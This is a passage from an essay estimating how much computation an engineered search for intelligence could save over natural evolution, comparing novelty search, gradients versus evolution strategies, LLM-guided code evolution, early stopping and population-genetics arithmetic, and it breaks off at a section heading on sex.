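In the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 tests and the goal-directed search needed 56,334. Each run could continue for 250,000 tests, so in the hard maze the goal-directed search used at least 3 million tests per success, counting its failed runs. Novelty search used about 42,000. The robot and the kind of mutation were the same, so the choice of fitness function alone changed the number of tests needed per success by a factor of more than 70. In a separate experiment with simulated two-legged walkers, novelty search produced controllers that walked significantly further than those from a search that rewarded walking.

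Novelty search depended heavily on its setting. In the maze with missing walls, robots could always reach somewhere new by leaving and wandering off in a slightly different direction, without getting better at navigating mazes. Novelty search failed in 95 of 100 runs there, and its small lead over the goal-directed search was not statistically significant. A search for intelligence could face the same problem on a larger scale, because there are endless ways to behave differently without behaving more intelligently.

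Novelty search also relies on a designer to decide which differences count. Lehman and Stanley compared robots only by where they finished in a maze, which is closely related to the task of reaching a particular place in it. Novelty search still worked when they divided the maze into just 16 squares and ignored differences within each square, although it took about three times as many tests. But the squares still reflected the layout of the maze, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for general intelligence.

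A designer who wants to keep a goal can use a series of easier tests, or preserve a variety of candidates so that they don't all reach the same dead end. Lehman and Stanley reply that these methods help but don't solve the problem, since a series of tests works only if somebody can identify the right steps in advance. Results from Avida weaken this reply a little, because many different sets of rewards led to EQU. However, Avida's programmers knew precisely how EQU could be built from simpler logic functions.

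The argument for open-ended search does not rule out an efficiency gain, because a designer can reward novelty if that works better. But rewarding novelty means testing many candidates whose behaviour has nothing to do with intelligence, which selecting directly for intelligence was meant to avoid, so some of the gain would be lost.

### Measuring intelligence well enough to select for it

A fitness function for intelligence needs a test, and the breeder's equation shows how much an inaccurate test weakens selection. If test scores were perfectly correlated with intelligence, parents chosen from the top quarter of scorers would be 1.27 standard deviations more intelligent than average. Their advantage would fall to 0.64 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.13 with a correlation of 0.1. A test with a correlation of 0.1 selects for intelligence no more strongly than natural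 selection does when survival depends equally on 100 traits, including intelligence.

The guppy researchers selected for brain size, which is only indirectly related to intelligence. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size but by 11.9% in the number of neurons. Kotrschal and colleagues had tested whether the larger brains worked better by giving fish a learning test after two generations. They placed a card with two symbols at one end of the tank and a card with four at the other, and always put food beside the same number of symbols. They then removed the food and recorded which card each fish approached first. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones.

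The biologists Healy and Rowe doubted that this result showed better cognition. They suggested that the small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to learn, or that the large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013), Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues replied that all the fish had eaten every day, because the training sessions provided their only food. Untrained fish from the same lines had shown no difference in preference.

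Even if the reply is right, different tests give different results. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) had males swim through a maze to reach a female, because food did not motivate them very well. The large-brained males learned the route faster. But in a test that repeatedly switched which choice earned the reward, brain size did not predict how females learned. A breeder who selected the best performers on one test might not get fish that were better at the other.

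Selection favours any way of scoring well, including ways that do not require the intended ability. If a card with four symbols always had more ink on it than a card with two, a fish could pass the number test by choosing the darker card. Kotrschal and colleagues guarded against shortcuts based on size by training the fish with four small symbols and two large ones, then testing them with symbols of equal size. A search through billions of candidates would have far more chances to find a shortcut that its designers had missed. Once candidates that use the shortcut take over the population, a higher score no longer indicates greater intelligence.

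Avida's designers could close such loopholes because EQU has an exact definition. A program received no reward if even one of the 32 digits was wrong, and no extra reward for performing the same function twice. General intelligence has no comparable definition. In the *Superintelligence* discussion, KatjaGrace suggested that people who evolved an AI this way would have a good idea of how intelligent it was at each stage, since they would have been selecting for intelligence. Another participant worried that the measure would be too fuzzy to rely on. A third suspected that human intelligence came from an arms race among equally intelligent people, and asked what series of problems could replace it.

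Designers can change the test frequently, keep some problems secret and check the best candidates on unfamiliar tasks, but all of this adds work. Suppose that a test ten times longer raises the correlation with intelligence from 0.1 to 0.5. Selection becomes five times more effective, so the search needs a fifth as many generations, but each test takes ten times as long, so the total testing time doubles. The longer test would still be better if the shorter one had a loophole, because no number of generations selected with the shorter test would be enough.

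## What is gained by replacing random mutation?

In nature, new candidates for selection come from random mutation. Shulman and Bostrom point to two kinds of waste in this. Mutations that have reliably killed their carriers keep occurring, and natural selection makes no use of similarities among the effects of different mutations. If forty ways of disabling a gene have all proved harmful, an engineer would expect the forty-first to be harmful too and wouldn't test it, but in a wild population it still occurs and kills an animal.

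Excluding lethal mutations probably saves less computation than it seems to. An embryo that dies before its brain works adds almost nothing to the computation needed for a plain replay of evolution, so even if nine out of ten mutants died that early, leaving them out would reduce the total only slightly.

A search can gain more by using similarities. Yampolskiy describes a system that evolved computer programs through random changes. It took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi" and 6,057,200 to produce one that printed "I love all humans". Fifteen extra characters made the search about a thousand times longer, and what worked for one phrase did not help it print another. An engineer can do better by calculating the effects of small changes or training a model to predict them.

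### What a gradient adds

A tiny network might multiply its input by three adjustable numbers, or weights, one after another. If the input is 2 and the weights are 3, 0.5 and 4, the running values are 6, 3 and 12, and the final value is the score. To find out which weight affects the score most, a program could raise each one by 0.01 in turn and run the network again. The score would rise to 12.04 for the first weight, 12.24 for the second and 12.03 for the third, so their effects per unit of change are 4, 24 and 3. This takes four runs, one with the original weights and one for each change.

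Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a gradient in a neural network, gets the same three numbers from a single run by working backwards. The effect of the third weight is the value that entered it, 3. The value entering the second weight is 6, and that weight's output is multiplied by 4, so the weight's effect is 6 × 4 = 24. The value entering the first weight is 2, and that weight's output is multiplied by 0.5 and then by 4, or by 2 altogether, so the weight's effect is 2 × 2 = 4. Each step reuses a product from the step before.

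The backward pass takes about twice as many multiplications as the forward run, so computing the gradient takes about as many as three forward runs, however many weights there are. For a chain of 1,000 weights, backpropagation takes roughly 3,000 multiplications. Estimating the gradient by changing the weights one at a time takes 1,001 runs of 1,000 multiplications each, or about a million.

A program can also change all the weights at random at once and see what happens to the score. Each trial gives only one number, which shows how far the gradient points in that random direction. Averaging over many trials gives an estimate of the whole gradient. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, derive its accuracy for changes small enough that the score responds in proportion. For n parameters and N random directions:

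**average squared error ÷ squared length of the gradient = (n + 1) / N**

With 1,000 parameters and 10 directions, the error is typically ten times as long as the gradient. With about 1,000 directions they are equally long, and with 100,000 the error is a tenth as long as the gradient.

A search can make progress with bad estimates by taking more and smaller steps, so that the errors partly cancel. *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017) showed that such methods usually need at most about n times as many steps as methods that use the gradient, where n is the number of variables being adjusted. The proof covers convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no low points above the minimum where a search could get stuck. A real search may need far fewer steps than this limit.

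### Ten orders of magnitude

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, applied this reasoning to evolution in 2014, in a comment in the *Superintelligence* reading group. He wrote that gradients can speed up the training of a neural network by a factor of up to its number of parameters. He thought this could already save ten orders of magnitude compared with evolution, the largest of several savings he suggested.

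A gain of that size requires about 10^10 parameters that evolution adjusted by something like random trial. The human genome, with its few billion bits, comes close if every bit counts as a parameter. But much of the genome has little to do with brains, and its letters are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly. The brain's synapses are better candidates for gradual adjustment, but learning already does much of that adjusting, and nobody knows how closely the brain's learning follows a gradient. If it follows one closely, training an artificial brain with gradients gains little on the inner search, because the large gain comes only where gradients replace mutation.

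Even over 10^10 parameters, the gain depends on the shape of the fitness function. A random estimate of the gradient pushes the candidate in many wrong directions, and this does harm only where the score bends away sharply. The standard calculation for a smoothly curved, bowl-shaped function gives this limit:

**steps needed, relative to using the exact gradient ≤ 1 + (k + 1) / N**

Here k is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature, which is roughly the number of directions that matter. With a billion parameters and 30 random directions per step, the search could need 33 million times as many steps if the function curves equally in every direction. If it curves equally in only 50 directions and is flat in the rest, the search needs at most 2.7 times as many. Malladi and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2023 for MeZO, a method that adjusts language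 models without gradients.

### Training language models by random changes

Large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, provide a test because they have billions of parameters. Developers first train them with gradients to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then adjust them for particular tasks (fine-tuning).

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned such models with an evolution strategy. At each step, the program makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to every parameter in each copy. It scores the copies on the task, averages their noise with more weight on the better scorers, and moves the model in that direction. No copy survives into the next step, so despite its name, the procedure is more like a rough estimate of the gradient than like natural selection.

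Kaya and Hashemi's formula gives an error about 15,000 times as long as the gradient for 30 copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. Yet the evolution strategy worked when Qiu and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a task in which the model has to use arithmetic to combine given numbers and reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared it with two widely used forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, giving each method the same number of practice questions.

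| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In most cases the evolution strategy needed less than a fifth as many question attempts to match reinforcement learning. Both methods rely on noisy estimates of the gradient. A right-or-wrong mark on a finished answer can't be traced back through the choice of each word, so PPO and GRPO, the reinforcement learning methods, also have to estimate the gradient from sampled answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show a gain from giving up exact gradients, and it cannot show how much an exact gradient would save.

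Later work found that even 30 copies may be more than necessary. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) improved models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with just two. Earlier attempts with two had failed largely because programs rescale the scores to a standard spread at every step. With only two scores, rescaling makes every difference the same size, so a copy that wins by one lucky answer moves the model as far as one that wins by fifty. Removing the rescaling solved the problem. Cho and Han do not claim that two copies are always enough, and the smallest models seem to need more. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64, while models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were much less sensitive to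 the number of copies. If the penalty were proportional to the number of parameters, the larger models would have needed more copies.

The likely explanation is that changing a pretrained model's weights in most directions hardly affects its performance. According to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), the improvement per step levels off at about 30 copies, and models fine-tuned this way drift almost exactly as far as a random walk would. Nearly all the movement is noise, and it does little damage to performance on the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the low "intrinsic dimensionality" of language models, meaning that a model can learn a new task by adjusting its weights along relatively few directions.

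Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, go further and argue that pretraining moves a model's parameters into a region where many nearby settings are specialized for different tasks. For some tasks, most random changes to the parameters improve accuracy. A follow-up study, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), found a smaller effect. It made 300 randomly changed copies of each of 18 models at several noise levels, kept the 20 copies of each model that did best on a set of school mathematics problems, and tested those on new problems. For six models, none of the 20 copies beat the original. Across all 18 models, an average of one in five did.

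Changing a model's parameters in a direction that barely affects the new task may still affect its other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned by evolution strategies lose some of their earlier abilities, and that their parameters change by orders of magnitude more than under GRPO. A search that had to preserve many abilities at once, as an animal lineage does, would have fewer directions in which it could move without harm.

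All of these experiments start with a model already trained with gradients, whereas natural selection had no pretrained brain. The closest comparison is therefore training from scratch. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* with a method called EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each large grid of parameters from two short lists of random numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid therefore needs 8,192 random numbers per candidate instead of 16.8 million. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. According to Kaya and Hashemi, the shortcut increases the sampling error for a grid of that size by only 0.098%.

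Sarkar and colleagues used this method to train a small language model from random starting values, with up to 1,048,576 candidates per step. With the largest population, the model predicted new text better than a conventional model (a Transformer) of the same depth and width trained with gradients. Its error was 3.40 bits per character-sized unit, compared with 3.58 for the Transformer, but it used about 180 times as much processor time. Populations of two, which can be enough for fine-tuning, did much worse.

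A Transformer of that size has around 5 million parameters, so 180 is far below n. But processor time probably understates the difference in computation, because the conventional model worked on only 16 stretches of text at a time, which leaves most of a modern processor idle. The million candidates each processed 100 characters per step, or about 10^8 in total. If the conventional model's stretches were also 100 characters long, its forward and backward passes over 1,600 characters took about as much computation as a forward pass over 5,000. On that assumption, the evolution strategy used about 20,000 times as many operations per step. The two models also had different designs and used different kinds of arithmetic, so neither ratio isolates the effect of the gradient.

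On this evidence, using the gradient saved two to four orders of magnitude for a network of a few million parameters. Nobody has measured how the saving grows for much larger networks trained from scratch. Christiano's figure of ten orders of magnitude remains possible for a network of 10^10 parameters, but it is the most the theory suggests, and the savings measured so far in smaller networks are well below the equivalent limit for their size.

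### Gradients through a lifetime

Backpropagation works well on the inner search because each learning step is short and its result is known at once. In the outer search, a design gets its score only after a lifetime of learning, so calculating a gradient requires tracing the effect of a small inherited change through every step of that learning.

Backpropagating through a long course of learning quickly becomes unmanageable. If the learner's state takes up a billion bytes and it learns in a million steps, storing every state for the backward pass takes 10^15 bytes. Programs can store fewer states and recalculate the rest, but this takes more computation. Compounding effects are a worse problem. If each step of learning enlarges the effect of an earlier change by just 1%, the effect grows by a factor of 10^43 over 10,000 steps. If each step shrinks it by 1%, almost nothing remains. Either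 way, the gradient is unusable. Some inherited changes, such as whether an animal has a certain type of cell, have no gradient at all. A program also can't backpropagate through the outside world, including the behavior of a real predator.

For these reasons, researchers who search for better learning rules often return to evolution strategies, which need only the final score. Sarkar and colleagues list several such projects and note that averaging over a population avoids exploding and vanishing gradients. The gradient's advantage is therefore hardest to obtain in the search for learning rules, which is the level at which evolution searched.

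*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) describes a search that obtained part of the gain from replacing random mutation. The team searched for a rule by which programs learn from reward, using a population of learners that played Atari video games. Each learner chose actions and made predictions whose meaning nobody had fixed in advance. A separate neural network served as the rule. It used what had happened in the game to set targets for the learner's actions and predictions, and the learner adjusted itself towards them. The team calculated how a small change to the rule would have altered the learners' later rewards, and changed the rule to increase those rewards. To keep the calculation manageable, they traced the effects back through only a short run of recent learning steps.

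The resulting rule outperformed all published rules designed by people on the 57 Atari games used to find it. It also beat published methods on ProcGen, a collection of games not used in the search. The best rule emerged after about 600 million steps of play per game, as much experience as three ordinary training runs. Human researchers generally need many more experiments than that to invent a new rule.

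The result shows that gradients can improve something like an inherited learning rule with little computation. But the search covered only a small part of what evolution had to find. People had designed the learners' networks, decided what information the rule could use, and chosen games that gave frequent scores. Cutting off the calculation after a few learning steps also hides benefits that appear only much later, such as those of a slow childhood that makes an adult more capable. The paper's count of game steps does not show how many more steps random mutation of the same rule would have taken.

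### Changes proposed by a trained model

Where no gradient exists, a designer can still replace random mutation with informed guesses. In recent systems, these guesses come from a large language model trained on a great deal of code. The program keeps an archive of candidates, usually pieces of computer code, along with their scores. It prompts the language model with some of the best ones to generate an improved version, then runs the new code, scores it and adds it to the archive. Selection works as in an ordinary genetic algorithm.

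Searches that use language models to write candidate programs now test far fewer of them than they did at first. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, sampled on the order of a million programs from its language model to find new mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, used a stronger model and needed thousands. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. Later that year, Sakana AI reported that its system ShinkaEvolve had matched or slightly beaten the best known way to pack 26 circles into a square after testing about 150 programs.

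These counts come from different problems, so the fall from a million to 150 does not measure a gain of nearly four orders of magnitude. It also doesn't show how much the evolutionary part contributes. When AlphaEvolve's developers removed the archive and had the model revise the same starting program every time, results got worse on both problems they tried. But *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that much simpler ways of using a language model matched or beat the elaborate systems in three areas, including mathematics. On the mathematical problems, success depended mainly on how human experts had set up the search and what they had put in the instructions.

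The count of candidates also leaves out the computation needed to propose each one. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) proposes comparing systems by the number of tokens, or word-sized units of text, that the language model processes. A model that uses 10^11 parameters for each token needs roughly 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a program of 1,000 tokens. If testing the program takes 10^9 FLOP, a search with random mutations could test 200,000 candidates with the computation needed for one proposal, so the guided search has to cut the number of candidates by a factor of more than 200,000 to save any computation. If testing takes 10^20 FLOP because the candidate first has to go through a long period of learning, the computation needed for the proposal is negligible. A search for intelligence would be much closer to this second case, where nearly every test avoided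 saves computation.

### Guided evolution of proteins

In directed evolution, chemists mutate a protein at random, test the variants in the laboratory, keep the best and repeat. A model that predicts which variants will work can reduce the number of tests needed.

In *Efficient evolution of human antibodies from general protein language models* (2023), Hie and colleagues used models trained on tens of millions of natural protein sequences to improve seven antibodies. The models picked out changes that made each sequence look more like a natural protein, without any information about what the antibody was meant to bind. The team tested 20 or fewer variants of each antibody over two rounds. Binding strength improved up to sevenfold in four antibodies that were already highly refined, and up to 160-fold in three that were not. The two variable parts of an antibody have about 230 amino acids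 in total, and each could change into 19 others, giving more than 4,000 possible single changes. Finding several good ones in 20 tests suggests that this method needs roughly 10 to 100 times fewer tests than trying single changes at random, depending on how common good changes are.

A model can also learn from the tests themselves, using similarities between variants in a way that natural selection cannot. In *Active Learning-Assisted Directed Evolution*, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked on an enzyme in which the best change at any of five positions depends on the other four, giving 20^5, or 3.2 million, possible combinations. After each round of tests, the team retrained a model on the results and used it to choose the next variants. Three rounds, covering about 0.01% of the combinations, raised the yield of the desired product from 12% to 93%. Ordinary directed evolution would not have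 tried every combination either, so the untested 99.99% is not a measure of the saving. It would have changed one position at a time, which takes only 95 tests per round, but it could easily have got stuck at a combination that no single change would improve.

### Knowledge that the search did not have to find

Most of these gains depend on knowledge from outside the search. Random mutation took more than six million generations to find a program that printed "I love all humans". A current language model can write one at the first attempt because it has learned from the many programs people have already written to print text. The antibody models learned from sequences that had survived hundreds of millions of years of selection. Even the evolution strategies that need only two candidates per step start from models trained on a large part of what people have written.

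Engineers already have this knowledge, so the saving is real for a project that starts today. It is much weaker evidence of how hard intelligence is to find for a search that starts without the knowledge. Human minds wrote the text, and a plain replay counts the computation it took to evolve those minds. A language model that proposes a better learning rule may have been trained on most of the published research on learning rules, and the number of candidates it tests leaves out the work that went into that research. The gradient doesn't depend on earlier research in this way, because backpropagation would give the same three numbers for the three-weight network even if nobody had written about networks. Savings from the gradient alone would remain in a search that began with only a fitness function and random starting values, and Sarkar and colleagues' training from scratch comes closest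 to measuring them.

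## What is gained by testing candidates faster and more reliably?

A designer can also use less computation to test each candidate. In nature, each test lasts a whole life, and luck strongly affects the result. Christiano suggested that a shorter test could save five orders of magnitude, but his figure applies to humans, not to the worms and insects that account for most of the computation in a plain replay. In machine learning, researchers who stopped tests early or skipped them have mostly reported fourfold to thirtyfold savings. More reliable tests and smaller populations might save much more, depending on how common useful mutations are and how much they help.

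### An hour instead of a lifetime

In a 2014 comment in KatjaGrace's reading group, Christiano wrote that an hour in a carefully designed environment might measure a human's fitness about as well as nature does, because nature's measurement is poor. He estimated the saving at about five orders of magnitude. The arithmetic is right for humans, since a 25-year generation lasts about 219,000 hours.

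But shortening the tests for humans alone would hardly change the total, because humans make up a tiny part of a plain replay. They have at most a ten-millionth of the neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, and Cotra's estimate includes only nematodes. In the laboratory, the nematode *C. elegans* grows from egg to adult in about three days, so an hour's test would be only 72 times shorter. To save five orders of magnitude, the test would have to last less than three seconds. Many insects have one generation a year, so an hour's test would save nearly four orders of magnitude for them.

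Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the candidate also needs time to learn before the test. Intelligence tests for people take about an hour and predict school results fairly well, but the people taking them have already been learning for years. If a simulated child needed five years of learning first, the speedup would fall from five orders of magnitude to a factor of five.

Christiano thought a designer could skip most of this development. One way would be to copy what a parent has learned into its mutated offspring. This should work for small changes, but if a mutation changes the brain's layout or how it learns, the copied connections might no longer fit. Copying would also hide whether the new design could learn the same things by itself.

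Some abilities take longer than an hour to show, even in an adult. Examples are remembering something for months, following a plan whose benefits come years later, and earning the trust of people one meets repeatedly. A short test also favours fast learners over slower ones that eventually do better. Suppose one design gains 10 points an hour and stops at 50, while another gains 2 points an hour and reaches 200. The better design is behind for the first 25 hours, so a one-hour test would eliminate it.

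### Stopping weak candidates early

A designer can test some candidates for longer than others. In successive halving, the program tests all candidates briefly, discards the worst, and tests the rest for longer. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that starts with 81 candidates and keeps a third each round. The candidates are settings for a neural network, such as how quickly it learns, and one unit of testing is one pass through the training data.

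| Round | Candidates | Units for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole procedure takes 405 units. Testing all 81 candidates for 81 units each would take 6,561, or 16 times as many.

The same schedule could start with Christiano's hour and end with 20 years, which is about 3^11, or 177,147, hours. With 177,147 candidates, there would be 12 rounds of 177,147 hours each. The total is about 15,000 times less than testing every candidate for 20 years, and the winner still gets the full test. But the best candidate has to survive 11 cuts. With a 90% chance of surviving each cut, it would survive them all in 31% of searches. With a 50% chance, it would survive in only one search in 2,048, and having to repeat the search would reduce the saving to about sevenfold.

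According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), nobody knows in advance how well early results will match later ones, so Hyperband runs several schedules, some of which drop weak candidates sooner than others. Li and colleagues tested it on three sets of images and found it more than 20 times faster than random search, which trains every candidate fully. The schedule that dropped candidates soonest, used alone, did best on two of the three sets. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, a schedule that dropped them slightly later did best.

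Very short tests are enough for some networks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) compared ways of stopping tests early for fully connected networks, where every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Discarding candidates after a single pass through the data worked so well that more elaborate methods added little or nothing. Short tests may be less reliable for comparing animals with different brains, which probably differ more in how they learn than networks that differ only in their settings.

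*Hyperband*'s neural-network experiments could not have shown a saving of five orders of magnitude, because the longest test was only 81 to 256 times as long as the shortest. They also compare early stopping with full-length tests, while in nature many tests already end early. Most young animals die before they can breed, and a plain replay counts only the time they were alive. But many of those deaths have little to do with the quality of the brain, so a designer could still be better at choosing which candidates to stop.

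### Predicting the score or skipping the test

A program can also predict a candidate's final score from the beginning of its test. *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search using Performance Prediction* (2017) added such predictions to Hyperband. After 100 candidates had trained for a given time, a model trained on their results began stopping later candidates that looked unpromising. Reusing prediction models from earlier searches made new searches up to seven times faster.

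Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *ICICLE*, describe a small neural network that predicts how a partly observed learning curve will continue, so that a search can decide which candidates to pause and which to resume. The network was trained on artificial curves. On a benchmark of 86 tasks, it still led to better settings overall than a competing method trained on related tasks, although there was no clear difference on two of the three groups of tasks.

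With 1.28 million parameters, this network adds very little computation. But its predictions depend on new curves resembling the artificial ones. The first search for human-level intelligence would have no completed examples to check those predictions against, and a design that learned slowly for years before suddenly becoming capable might look like a failure during those years.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) combined several of these methods. It evolved complete learning algorithms from empty programs, using 65 mathematical operations of the kind people learn by the end of high school. Even for trivial tasks, as few as one program in 10^12 may be any good, so the search had to test programs very quickly.

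The team first made the test smaller by reducing tiny photographs from 3,072 numbers each to between 8 and 256. Each program had to learn to tell two kinds of object apart in these reduced images. The ability carried over to the original images, where the best evolved algorithm classified 84.1% correctly after the researchers tuned its constants, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer neural network designed by people.

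The search also skipped duplicates. Many mutations change a program's code without changing what it does, for example by storing a number that nothing uses. To detect duplicates, the search ran each new program on 10 training examples and 10 test examples and turned its 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If an earlier program had the same fingerprint, the new one received the same score without a full test, which could involve 10,000 examples per task. This made the search four times faster.

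Finally, the search stopped training any program that scored below a minimum, which it kept adjusting to stay above three quarters of the distinct scores in the population. This saved 75% of the computation, which would make testing four times faster, although the paper reports a fivefold speedup. Together, early stopping and the duplicate check made testing 16 to 20 times faster.

A follow-up, *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (Gillard, Jonany and colleagues, 2023), applied the duplicate check to other searches, including one for image-recognition networks and one for reinforcement learning algorithms. With the same amount of computation, the check made every search faster, and the final results were as good or better. The paper confirmed this on data the searches had not used, which the 2020 experiments had not done.

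Skipping duplicates would probably save less in a replay of animal evolution. Many mutations have no effect on the brain, but an animal with two parents also inherits a new combination of their genes. Exact duplicates would therefore be rarer than among programs copied from a single parent.

### Good mutations that disappear by chance

Natural selection is an unreliable test as well as a slow one. An animal with a slightly better brain can still die in a flood or fail to find a mate. In 1927, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new mutation with a small advantage s spreads through a large population with a probability of only about 2s.

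Suppose that the population is stable and that each carrier of the mutation leaves 1 + s copies on average, with the actual number varying randomly around that. If s is 0.01, the first carrier has a 36% chance of leaving no copies at all. If p is the chance that the mutation survives in the long run, it disappears only if the descendants of every copy die out, so:

**1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)**

For small s, the solution is close to p = 2s. About 98% of mutations with a 1% advantage therefore disappear, nearly always while they are still rare. A search that recognised and kept every beneficial mutation would need such a mutation to appear only once, instead of 50 times on average. For a mutation with a 0.1% advantage, it would be once instead of 500 times.

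This saves much computation only if the mutation is slow to appear. Suppose it occurs once in 10^8 births. In a population of 10,000, it appears once every 10,000 generations. About 50 copies must appear before one succeeds, which takes about 500,000 generations, and that copy takes another 1,800 to spread. Keeping the first copy makes the process about 42 times faster. In a population of a billion, the mutation appears 10 times in every generation. The 50 copies then appear within five generations, but the successful one takes 4,100 to spread, so keeping the first copy saves almost nothing. Abundant worms and insects are closer to the second case.

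Recognising a small advantage also takes many tests. The number of offspring typically varies by about 1 from one carrier to the next, which is 100 times the size of a 1% advantage. If that number is the only measure, averaging it over 40,000 lives gives a standard error of 0.005, which is small enough to tell a 1% advantage from a 1% disadvantage about 98% of the time.

Suppose that one mutation in 1,000 has a 1% advantage and the rest have a 1% disadvantage. Testing each mutation over 40,000 lives would keep nearly every good one, but it would take 40 million lives per useful mutation. Under natural selection, most mutations disappear much sooner. A line of carriers with a 1% disadvantage includes about 100 animals on average before it dies out, and so does a line with a 1% advantage that disappears by chance. Because 98% of good mutations are lost this way, 50,000 mutations have to arise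 for each success, but at 100 lives each, that takes only 5 million lives, an eighth as many. A designer with an equally noisy test would therefore do better to give up on most mutations early.

The large gains come from making each test less noisy. If the random variation were ten times smaller, 400 tests of each mutation would be enough, and the search would need about 12 times fewer tests than nature. If it were a hundred times smaller, four tests would be enough, and the search would need more than a thousand times fewer. Cotra thought artificial environments could provide much cleaner tests than nature. A program can give a parent and its offspring exactly the same tasks, with the same random events, and protect both from accidents. Christiano also suggested using past performance to estimate fitness. He thought this, better mutation rates and similar improvements might together save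 a few orders of magnitude.

Making the tests too uniform, however, can change what the search finds. In one experiment, Real and colleagues used a search to find programs that reproduce the behaviour of a small neural network. With a single task, the evolved program contained the right weights. When the search used many tasks, each with different weights, it evolved a program that could learn them, and even reinvented backpropagation. A single fixed task gives more consistent scores, but a program can score well on it without learning. A designer who wants general intelligence therefore has to vary the tasks and run the extra tests this requires.

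### Smaller populations

The number of animals in a natural population depends on how many the environment can support. Cotra argued that since nothing had adjusted these numbers to save computation, they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

The example of a mutation that gives a 1% advantage and occurs once in 10^8 births shows how much faster and more reliable testing could matter. The total number of lives is the population size multiplied by the number of generations it takes for a successful copy of the mutation to appear and spread.

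| Population | Generations until a successful copy appears | Generations to spread | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 500,000 | 1,800 | 5 × 10^9 |
| 10^6 | 5,000 | 2,800 | 8 × 10^9 |
| 10^9 | 5 | 4,100 | 4 × 10^12 |
| 10^12 | Less than 1 | 5,500 | 6 × 10^15 |

Reducing the population from a trillion to a million saves nearly six orders of magnitude. Reducing it further saves little, because the mutation then takes longer to appear.

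The table exaggerates the gain because it follows one mutation at a time. A larger population produces more useful mutations, and in species that reproduce sexually, many of them can spread together. If a thousand times as many spread at once in the larger population as in the smaller one, the gain falls to less than three orders of magnitude.

Small populations also lose genetic variety quickly. In a population of 50 animals, chance removes about 1% of it in each generation, and half is gone after 69 generations. A population of a million takes about 1.4 million generations to lose half. Chance also affects a mutation's spread much more than selection does when the mutation's advantage is much smaller than one divided by the population size. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with an advantage of 0.001% spreads little more often than one with no effect. If intelligence depended on many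 improvements that small, shrinking the population would stop the search from finding them.

Variety also helps a search get past a harmful step, like those that preceded EQU in some of the Avida populations. When more organisms carry a harmful mutation, it is more likely that one of them will acquire a second mutation that makes the first useful. A designer could save even more work by leaving out whole species that were not ancestors of humans, but could identify those species only in hindsight.

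AutoML-Zero ran many processes, each with its own population of 100 to 1,000 programs. The largest experiments ran 10,000 processes. From time to time, each process replaced half of its programs with a random sample from all the others. Half of the processes worked on handwritten digits instead of photographs, and this mixture led to better final results on the photographs than using either kind of image alone.

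A computer can also preserve variety using fewer resources than nature does. Real and colleagues kept duplicate programs in the population without testing them, because programs that behave identically now may respond differently to later mutations. In nature, a gene survives only in living organisms, but a computer can store a billion designs without running any of them. However, if human intelligence arose from competition among equally intelligent people, stored designs are not enough, and the search has to run the competitors' brains too.

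## Is natural selection a better search than the argument assumes?

The efficiency gains discussed so far depend on a designer starting with a search as good as nature's and then improving it. A simple genetic algorithm may not be that good. Its programmer usually decides in advance how genomes encode candidates and how mutations alter them, and the candidates often learn nothing during their lives. In nature, sex brings together useful mutations from different lineages, the organisation of the genome evolves, and animals learn. A search without these features could take more computation than a plain replay of evolution, which would make the efficiency gain less than one.

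### What sex adds

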